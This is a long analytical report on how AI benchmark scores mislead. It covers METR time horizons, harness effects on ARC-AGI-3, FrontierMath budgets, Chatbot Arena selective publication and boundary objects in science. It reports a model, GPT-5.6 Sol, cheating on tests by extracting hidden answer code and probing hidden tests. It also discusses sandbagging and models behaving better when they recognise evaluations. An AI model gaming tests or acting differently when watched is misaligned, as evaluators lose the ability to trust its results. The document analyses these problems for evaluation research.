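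A wide interval is acceptable for a release gate if its upper end is still safe. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR judged the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" with respect to automating AI research or copying itself without permission. A model with an interval of 5 to 66 hours would be much harder to clear this way.

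Forecasts also assume that the trend will continue on tasks longer than any in the suite. METR's original paper extrapolated it to a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, by 2030. But no task in the suite took more than 30 hours, and none required working with other people, as people usually do on month-long projects. The post by the method's author warns that different reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends.

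The horizon also applies only to the kind of work that METR tests. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. Its human testers lacked the background that an employee has, so a two-hour task is more like two hours for a new hire. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are so unrealistic, and its human sample so small and biased, that the results show almost nothing about mass automation or catastrophe. That is a fair warning against careless forecasts, but it is less damaging to the trend, because a biased sample of people would make every model's horizon too long or too short by a similar factor and leave the doubling time much the same.

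### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three different 50% horizons for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its basic harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

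| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The differences come from how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, and it honestly succeeds in two, honestly fails in three and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 40% if METR excludes them and 70% if they count as successes. Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that mattered most for its horizon, and some of those tasks had no data left once the cheating attempts were excluded.

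A researcher comparing Sol with other models should probably use 11.3 hours, since METR applied the same rule to the others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison may still be unfair to Sol, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, and Sol lost more attempts to cheating than the other models did.

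None of the three figures is quite right for a release gate. If the danger is that a model could automate AI research, 270 hours is too high, because copied answers are no evidence that it could. But 11.3 hours may be too low, because a company that wanted real research from Sol would close the loopholes and reword the instructions, and might then get more from it. The safety team needs to know how Sol performs under those conditions, which it can't learn by rescoring the old attempts. If the danger is instead that a model will break out of its restrictions, the cheating itself is the most relevant result, and the length of the task doesn't matter.

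The cheating can count both for and against a claim of intelligence. Finding an exploit in unfamiliar software takes skill, but not the skill measured by how long the task takes a human. Someone who reads the answer to a week-long task in hidden code has not shown they can do the week's work. So 11.3 hours is the safest figure to cite here too, as a cautious estimate of what Sol did within the rules.

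METR didn't consider any of the three robust. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

By November METR had a larger suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse when the work required judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of them useful. Longer tasks make it possible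 to measure models that are too capable for the earlier suite, but they don't settle how to score a model that cheats.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra was about memory. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on interactive puzzle games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it with only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

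OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, only one of which, "Provider Adapter", uses OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort.

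| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

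Astra did better with OpenAI's memory features and reasoning turned off than it did without those features at maximum reasoning effort. Retained reasoning therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Better access to the history of the game may matter just as much.

OpenAI based its claim that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3 on the 99.9% score. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says in a footnote that the two settings match real-world use better and don't specifically target the benchmark. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but did not claim that the model was AGI.

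ARC Prize has good reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a handmade harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the intelligence behind the 97.1% evidently came from the people who made the harness. But OpenAI's settings contain no hints about the games, and mainly let Astra remember its own work. Human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so it seems odd to take this away from the model if the aim is to compare it with a person. The 99.9% is arguably the better evidence of how well Astra handles these games.

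Chollet seems to accept part of this. Noqta reports that he would forbid harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings open to every user of a model. This distinction is sensible but can be hard to apply, since a developer could add a general feature because it helps on a famous test.

Astra's 62.7% is the better score for comparing models, because other models have taken the test in the same harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 about 30%. But a shared harness doesn't treat models equally if one was trained to rely on saved reasoning and another wasn't. The order of the models, or at least the gaps between them, may depend on the harness. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness. That figure is unverified and doesn't justify ranking Opus 5 level with Astra, but if it is roughly right, changing the software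 can eliminate a lead of more than 30 points.

If ARC-AGI-3 were a release gate, a safety team that relied on the Standard harness would have badly underestimated Astra, much as a team that tested GPT-4 with an early SWE-bench harness would have underestimated it. The higher score also cost less to get, so an attacker would have had no reason to settle for the lower one.

### A fixed budget for open problems

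The ARC-AGI-3 results differ because of memory. Money can also make results differ, as Epoch AI found with a benchmark of unsolved mathematics. Paul Erdős left hundreds of unanswered questions when he died in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult from those still open in August 2026. A model solves one by proving or disproving it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof.

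In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain why they fixed the test conditions for their benchmark. AI companies had announced impressive solutions to open problems, but outsiders often couldn't tell how many problems the companies had tried, what they had spent or how much mathematicians had helped. So every model got one attempt per problem, without human help, and could spend up to $300 and 72 hours.

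Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra solved three more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states twice that 5 of 68 is not a benchmark score.

That is right for comparing models, since the other four didn't get the extra attempts. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. But the five is the relevant figure for anyone who wants to know what Astra can do. Astra solved Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, in two of four attempts, and the cheaper solution cost $405. The other two extra solutions cost $363 and $617. A budget of $300 excluded all three, although a well-funded laboratory could easily afford a few hundred dollars more, as could a criminal group if these had been tests of hacking.

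More money doesn't always help. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without solving any. If Astra's success rates are accurate, a single attempt at each of the 68 conjectures with a larger budget would solve about three on average. The score therefore depends on both the budget and whether the model gets one attempt or several.

Even a fixed budget needs judgement. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness charged the model at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost between $545 and $572. Astra solved problem 1 during this official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because the true cost was $405. This correction was imperfect because Astra could check its remaining budget as it worked, and the figure it was given was too high. It might have worked differently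 with the correct figure.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI keeps separate lists of solutions from its official runs, its other attempts and outsiders, so readers can choose the set that suits their question.

### Whether publishing several scores is enough

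ARC Prize has promised to report scores for both harnesses from now on. Perhaps everyone should do the same and publish all the scores with clear labels. This has no downside for readers and gives each of them a better chance of finding the score they need.

Labelling the scores didn't prevent confusion over Astra. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored about 8 times as much as Sol, not 13 times. OpenAI's launch table had put the two figures side by side, with the difference in a footnote, and TNW had repeated the comparison itself. The labels did help TNW correct its mistake, which it could do only because ARC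 Prize had published the full table.

Labels are less useful to someone who has to act. A policy might require extra safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon above 40 hours. Sol would be below that line at 11.3 hours and above it at 71 or 270. METR published all three figures with the reasons for each, but a company would still have to choose one. If it chooses after seeing them, it can pick 11.3 hours and release the model without the extra safeguards, and the gate loses the main advantage of a rule made in advance.

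Evaluators can publish scores only for conditions that someone has tested. METR's three horizons for Sol all come from the same attempts, scored in different ways. Testing more conditions is expensive. ARC Prize's twelve Astra runs cost about $359,000 at list prices, for one model on one benchmark.

A more efficient approach is to report how results change with the conditions. METR has tried this with its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value on smaller budgets, and the human on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Companies with budgets of $1,000 and $100,000 can both learn from such a result, although METR stresses that its estimate of human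 costs is very uncertain.

### Declaring the conditions for each use

Part of the dispute is about facts, and more testing could settle it. If many models kept the same order in the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses, researchers could use either. ARC Prize plans to report both, which should eventually provide the evidence. Forecasters could likewise compare time horizons with records of real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's internal data already show slower growth than METR's chart suggests. If that is correct, it counts against using the chart to forecast real work, but not against using it to compare models.

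People want to know different things from research measures, release gates and claims about intelligence, so evaluators can declare the conditions for each use before they run the test. For research, they would fix the same harness, budget and number of attempts for all models. For a release gate, they would allow at least as much money, time and engineering as a plausible attacker would have. For a claim about intelligence, they would list the help the model may have and explain why that help doesn't do the model's thinking for it. The same tasks could serve all three uses, but evaluators would have to run them more than once.

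Such a declaration can change the headline score. Astra solved problem 1, one of Erdős's oldest, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count the solution because it cost $105 more than the limit. Counting it would have raised the score from 3% to 4%.

Declared test conditions are weaker when the people who set them allow exceptions. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, yet each of its twelve Astra runs cost over $17,000. ARC Prize did publish the costs, and the public would know less about Astra if it had kept to its limit. But a developer that wanted to exceed a limit for worse reasons could make the same argument.

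Test conditions declared in advance sometimes fail to produce a usable result. METR had decided long before it tested Sol that cheating would count as failure. Under that rule, Sol's result was 11.3 hours, but METR declined to rely on it. An evaluator using the test as a research measure can leave the result out and wait for a better test. A company using it to decide on a release still has to make the decision, so it should also declare in advance what it will do if the test gives no usable answer.

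## Whether use in marketing and release decisions spoils the measurement

A benchmark score can mislead even when evaluators state their test conditions in advance, because developers have a stake in the result. Goodhart's law, an idea from economic policy, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a developer has ten weeks before a launch. A week of general improvements raises both the model's ability and its score on the 500 invented tasks by 1 point. A week of training on similar tasks raises the score by 3 points but leaves ability unchanged. If customers choose by score, the developer gains most by spending all ten weeks on similar tasks, which raises the score by 30 points without making the model more able.

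A score can fail to reflect a model's ability in at least four ways. Developers can train on the test's own questions, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. They can also train on similar questions or publish only their best results. Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Pressure in both directions

A company advertising a model wants high benchmark scores, but it may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, because a high one can bring extra safeguards, delays and restrictions on sales.

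Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to play a significant role in showing that high-risk systems are accurate and robust enough for the EU's AI Act, so providers of those systems will want to score well. Under the Act, benchmark results can also lead the Commission to put extra duties on providers of general-purpose models, so some of them may want to score badly.

Developers can lower a score more easily than they can raise it, for example by using a poor harness or allowing one attempt instead of five. Eriksson and colleagues also cite evidence that people can program models to underperform on tests, a practice researchers call sandbagging.

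A test used for both marketing and release decisions could give less distorted scores than a test used for only one, because the two pressures would partly cancel. Suppose a high score on the invented test helps to sell a model, but a score of 85% triggers extra safeguards. A developer that drilled its model on the test would risk crossing the threshold, and one that held its model back would have a lower score to advertise. But the developer could avoid this trade-off by running the test twice, with its best harness for the launch and a plain one for the safety team. It also has little reason to advertise how well a model troubleshoots work with viruses, so the pressure on scores in such tests is mostly downward.

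The best-known cases of gaming involve scores that were too high, perhaps partly because these are easier to catch. Anyone who tries a model can notice that it is worse than advertised, but exposing a score that is too low on a safety test requires someone to draw out a dangerous ability that the developer missed or hid.

### The best of 27 scores

Much of the evidence on selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena, a website run by the organisation LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for estimating skill from contests between pairs. On the usual scale, a model rated *R*_A beats one rated *R*_B with this probability:

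P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its contests, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and released only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released the Llama 4 model family in April 2025.

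Picking the luckiest of several equally good versions inflates a rating on the site, just as it inflates a score on a fixed set of tasks. Singh and colleagues' own models had 95% margins of roughly 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With that error, the highest score would exceed the true rating by these amounts on average:

| Equally good versions tested | Average inflation of the best score |
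|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 27 | 22 points |
| 50 | 25 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference between the identical copies' scores is ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the better of two noisy scores will, on average, report a higher score than one who tests a single copy.

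The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper puts the gain in one place at about 100 points for 10 versions and in another at about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena replies that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers chose that amount arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

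Part of this disagreement is about what counts as inflation. If Meta's 27 versions really differed in quality, the winner may have deserved much of its lead. The contest would still be unfair to a laboratory that tested only one version, but the winner's rating would be fairly accurate. Only the luck in a winning score is measurement error, and LMArena is right that new votes dilute it. If luck adds 11 points to a rating based on 3,000 votes, the inflation would fall to about 5.5 points after 6,000 votes in total and about 1 point after 30,000. LMArena could remove the inflation immediately by discarding the votes that the developer used to choose the version.

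LMArena planned to label a score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes, but only if more than ten versions had been tested at once. A developer testing ten equally good versions could therefore avoid the label and still expect an early bonus of about 17 points. Singh and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, under which LMArena would publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time.

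Both sides have a stake in the dispute. LMArena runs the site, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had submitted models and thought the site showed them too rarely. LMArena denies favouring large companies and says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

### Practice that improves only the score

Companies with models on the site can also collect the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received less than 30%.

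To measure how much training on Arena data helps, researchers trained several copies of a model on the same budget but varied the share of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, but the model improved little on other tasks.

LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same training would raise a rating based on human votes. The experiment still clearly illustrates Goodhart's law, because the ArenaHard score doubled with little improvement elsewhere.

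### Luck at the top of an honest leaderboard

The top score tends to be too high even if every developer submits one model and nobody practises for the test. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, call this the winner's curse. When many models have similar ability, the one in first place usually got there partly by luck.

One analysis estimated how much picking the top scorer inflates its score on SWE-bench Verified, using results for 173 models on the benchmark's 500 tasks. It drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the models on those tasks alone, and compared the winner's score on the sample with its score on the full test. It repeated this 5,000 times and scaled the average difference to a test of 500 tasks. By this estimate, the top score of 79.2%, which two models shared, was about 0.9 points too high.

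The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the 7 may have been real improvements, but the leaderboard alone isn't enough to tell. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the leading group instead of naming a winner.

A method for correcting the winner's score on a benchmark was tested by choosing a winner on half of the tasks and rescoring it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

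A longer test would reduce score inflation from luck, but it shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving it on SWE-bench Verified would take about 2,000 tasks. Keeping the tasks secret wouldn't help, since models can be lucky on secret tasks too.

### Llama 4 and the funding of FrontierMath

The Llama 4 dispute involved more than luck, because Chatbot Arena ranked a different version of Meta's model Maverick from the one Meta had released. That version took second place in April 2025, but The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long-context tasks* (2025) reports that it fell to fifth once LMArena adjusted for the style of its answers. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

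Meta did disclose in its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, that the rating of 1417 belonged to an "experimental chat version". But few readers would have guessed from those words that they couldn't download that version. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers.

LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

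The rating of 1417 may have accurately measured how much voters liked the experimental version. It misled people because they applied it to a different model. Private questions or a larger test wouldn't have prevented this mistake, but testing the released version corrected it within days.

The doubts about FrontierMath concerned access to the questions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. OpenAI cited FrontierMath results when it announced o3 in December 2024. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation and had agreed with Epoch AI to keep their partnership secret until the announcement. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

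The funding and the secrecy don't establish that OpenAI trained on the problems or that o3's score was wrong, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they say that such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But the deal meant that readers had to trust a company with a stake in the result, without knowing that it had paid for the test. Disclosing the funding and putting the promise in writing would have taken very little effort.

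In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50. Some of the errors may have been minor, but errors on that scale could distort scores at least as much as a conflict of interest.

People are more likely to look for errors in a benchmark that matters to them. OpenAI paid engineers to audit SWE-bench Verified because it relied on the results. The flaws in a test that nobody cited would probably have remained. The publicity that tempted Meta to submit a special version of Maverick also meant that many people were checking.

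### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI examined it in 2025 while trying to train models not to mislead people. The training greatly reduced covert misbehaviour in their tests but didn't eliminate it. In one experimental training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

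Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) acknowledges that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates the results. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports the researchers' finding that recognising a test made the models behave better.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of the tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure 7.9%. The measured rate is almost a fifth lower, but the model behaves no better outside the tests. The test is still informative at these rates of recognition, but if the model recognised nearly every test, evaluators could learn very little from a low misbehaviour rate.

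A capability score could become too low in a similar way, but the model would also need some reason to do badly.

The rise in awareness came from a single training run, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* notes that the investigation predates GPT-5. The 20.6% figure therefore shouldn't serve as an estimate for 2026 models.

Evaluation awareness also fits Goodhart's law less well than the other problems do. It may increase because models get better at detecting signs that a situation is artificial. If so, it would continue to increase even if companies stopped advertising their results.

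### How well the remedies work

Private test sets make it harder to train on the test's own questions, but a developer can still train a model on similar ones or submit a special version for testing.

New questions limit memorisation too. Ulurmak and Kurban describe LiveBench, a benchmark that draws on recent sources so that models are less likely to have seen the material. But new tests can become saturated quickly. In the study of 60 benchmarks that Ulurmak and Kurban cite, 54.5% of those more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. These figures suggest that replacing a benchmark every few years delays saturation less than one might hope, though they don't show that developers had gamed the tests.

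It would be easier for LMArena to publish every version's score, which would let readers see when a company had picked the best of 27 versions. Readers still couldn't tell how much of a score came from practice unless developers also disclosed their training data.

Many people already discount benchmark scores. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers, all of whom distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough guide. They relied more on colleagues when choosing a model. Eight people are too few to generalise from, but if other researchers behave similarly, inflated scores harm researchers less than buyers and journalists who have no such colleagues to ask.

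### A fresh test for old scores

To find out how far use has spoiled a benchmark, evaluators could write new tasks that test the same ability, keep them secret, and compare the results with published scores. A fall in the score wouldn't be enough, since the new tasks might be harder. They would also need to test models from before the benchmark became a target:

inflation = (published − fresh) for the new model − (published − fresh) for the old model

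Suppose an old model scores 50% on the published test and 44% on the fresh one, while a new model scores 80% and 65%. The old model's drop suggests that the fresh tasks are about 6 points harder. The new model drops 15 points, so its published score may be inflated by about 9. Evaluators should use several old models, because the difference in difficulty may vary from model to model.

Ulurmak and Kurban warn against inferring the cause of a failure from its symptoms, and a 9-point gap could have several causes. Evaluators could separate them by changing one condition at a time. If the new model does well on new questions in a familiar format but badly when the format changes, it was probably trained heavily on that format. If the developer's version scores higher than the released one on the same questions, the developer submitted a special version. If behaviour changes when evaluators disguise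 a test as ordinary work, the model was probably recognising the test.

Earlier studies found that years of repeated use left the ranking of models on ImageNet largely intact, which is evidence against the strongest reading of Goodhart's law. Among language models, however, unequal practice for the tests changed the rankings as well as the scores. Neither finding shows whether using benchmarks as release gates lowers scores.

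An outside team could investigate whether a company tried less hard on tasks that can trigger safeguards by testing the same model on those tasks and on tasks the company advertises. If the team consistently got higher scores than the company on both, it might just have better engineers. If it consistently got higher scores only on the tasks that can trigger safeguards, the company more likely had not tried as hard on those.

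## Whether shared procedures settle disagreement or hide it

People could draw opposite conclusions from a company's scores even if an outside team confirmed that the scores were accurate. Using the same test might gradually bring their views together, or they might keep disagreeing while quoting the same number. Sociologists found examples of both in other sciences long before the debates about language models began.

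### Specimens, cancer genes and cooperation without agreement

Annie Alexander, a keen amateur naturalist with a fortune from Hawaiian shipping and sugar, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, studied how the environment affects evolution. He depended on amateur collectors, hired field hands and university administrators, who had their own reasons for taking part.

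Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, asked how such different people built a research collection together. Part of the answer was that Grinnell wrote strict rules for collecting and describing specimens, so he could use animals that other people had caught. The other part was what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are things that several groups use together but understand differently. A boundary object must be "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". For example, the same bird could be a prize to the amateur who caught it and evidence about evolution to Grinnell.

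Star and Griesemer concluded that people can cooperate without consensus. The collectors didn't have to agree with Grinnell about evolution to bring him good specimens. Their account predicts that cooperation will be stable as long as each group can do its own work with the shared object. By the same reasoning, different understandings of the object should start to matter when the groups have to make one decision together.

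A benchmark fits the description of a boundary object fairly well, because its tasks and scoring rule stay fixed while people disagree about what a score means. A boundary object needs that shared core as well as differing interpretations, since almost anything can mean different things to different people. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, note that Star herself later objected to people calling everything open to different interpretations a boundary object.

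In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura described how cancer researchers in many laboratories adopted a "standardized package", which combined a theory that certain genes cause cancer with standard techniques for recombining DNA. The package moved easily between laboratories, and research on these genes grew quickly. In a 1992 chapter, Fujimura contrasted such packages with boundary objects. A package ties an idea to particular methods and leaves less room for interpretation, so it should be better at turning a claim into an accepted fact. But laboratories that adopt the methods may also adopt the theory and stop looking for alternatives.

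AI research may have gone through something similar. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which draws on interviews, archives and computational analysis covering 1956 to 2021, describes how benchmarks and deep learning (the training of large neural networks) reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which was deep learning's main strength. Deep learning models were also hard to understand, which made them harder to judge in any other way. The study argues that this combination led to very fast progress but also produced a "monoculture" and discouraged work on methods with other strengths. Researchers had largely settled which method scored best, and fewer of them asked whether accuracy was the right thing to reward.

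### How one range connected climate scientists and governments

Climate modellers needed a simple way to compare their models, so they checked how much warming each one produced when the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, a quantity called climate sensitivity. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues studied its history in 1998, and Lahn summarises their findings in *Boundary Objects*. Early assessments put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. In 1995 Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, made this range one of his main messages to governments at their first climate conference.

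Modellers had been using climate sensitivity to compare models, but officials took it as a fact about the planet. Their interest changed the research by giving scientists a reason to pin down the sensitivity of the real climate. Both groups could use the range, though for different purposes.

The range also lasted, and the IPCC's assessment completed in 2014 again gave 1.5°C to 4.5°C as likely, according to Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity*. NESSC's *Landmark paper on climate sensitivity* reports that a later assessment halved the range, to between 2.6°C and 4.1°C. So a shared range can stay in use for many years while the question remains open, and new evidence can still improve it.

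If the climate case is a guide, a shared procedure will be stable when it gives one simple figure that meets each group's needs and nobody has to settle what lies behind it. It will hide disagreement when the appearance of agreement becomes valuable in itself. Van der Sluijs and his co-authors (2010) later criticised the IPCC's search for consensus for giving too little exposure to scientific and political dissent. They thought this had politicised climate science and hindered a full political debate in the Netherlands.

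A number can also hide a choice of values. To compare greenhouse gases, IPCC scientists had to decide how many years of warming to count. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but leaves the air sooner, so a tonne of it counts for roughly 80 times as much over 20 years but less than 30 times as much over a century. The choice of time span depends partly on how much someone cares about the near future. The IPCC's first report offered three time spans as "candidates for discussion", but Lahn recounts that policymakers soon treated the measure as an unambiguous fact and used it to calculate allowable emissions and the price of carbon credits.

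Such arrangements can also collapse. In 2007 the IPCC published a box of figures showing how far developed countries would have to cut emissions to keep warming below 2°C. At first many negotiators accepted these figures as a common basis for sharing the effort. Then the scientists who had produced them also calculated cuts for developing countries. Critics objected that the result was unfair, and the original figures lost their authority.

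### The case that shared tests settle disputes

The case for shared tests is that two people can disagree about what intelligence is and still agree that one model fixed 400 bugs and another fixed 370. They can check each other's results and abandon methods that do worse. Requiring researchers to agree on a definition of intelligence first would have delayed much useful work.

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that people use benchmarks this way. It reports interviews held in September 2024 with 19 people in the United States, eight working in research, eight on products and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, and one researcher valued benchmarks because "the whole community knows you measure the same thing".

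People in research, product and policy work differed on what a better score was good for. In research, a better score was often enough by itself. The leader of one AI team said that a paper whose method didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. People in product and policy work wanted more than a better score. A software developer said he had never seen anyone decide on a launch because of a benchmark, and a policy researcher said that informing policy required knowing a model's absolute abilities. Another engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people.

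Low scores were also more often a reason to reject a model than high scores were a reason to choose one. This can be a sensible way to use a weak test. Suppose half the models a company considers are good enough for a job, and 95% of the good ones pass the benchmark, as do 50% of the bad ones. A pass raises the chance that a model is good from 50% to 66%, while a failure lowers it to 9%. The company can reject the failures with some confidence, but it needs more tests to choose among the rest.

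These interviews support Star and Griesemer's account. People used the same scores in different ways and mostly knew that they were doing so. The sample was small, though, and Hardy and colleagues found some participants through others. The participants had also all thought about benchmarks at work, and most of those in product and policy could run further tests of their own, which people who read a launch announcement usually can't do.

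### The case that shared tests hide disputes

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) points out that people use the same evaluations to market AI, govern it and argue for or against regulating it. The companies that sell AI also design many of the tests. Abdu and Jacobs argue that evaluations borrow authority from technical standards. NIST defines these standards as agreed ways of doing something, developed by experts in the subject and typically approved by a recognised body, but an evaluation may have gone through none of these steps.

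Abdu and Jacobs give the example of an online leaderboard where visitors can tick boxes to test models for "Ethics" or "Fairness". Each box produces a score, but someone first had to decide what counts as an ethical answer. In their view, such tests shift authority over questions like privacy and civil rights from people who know those fields to people who know AI.

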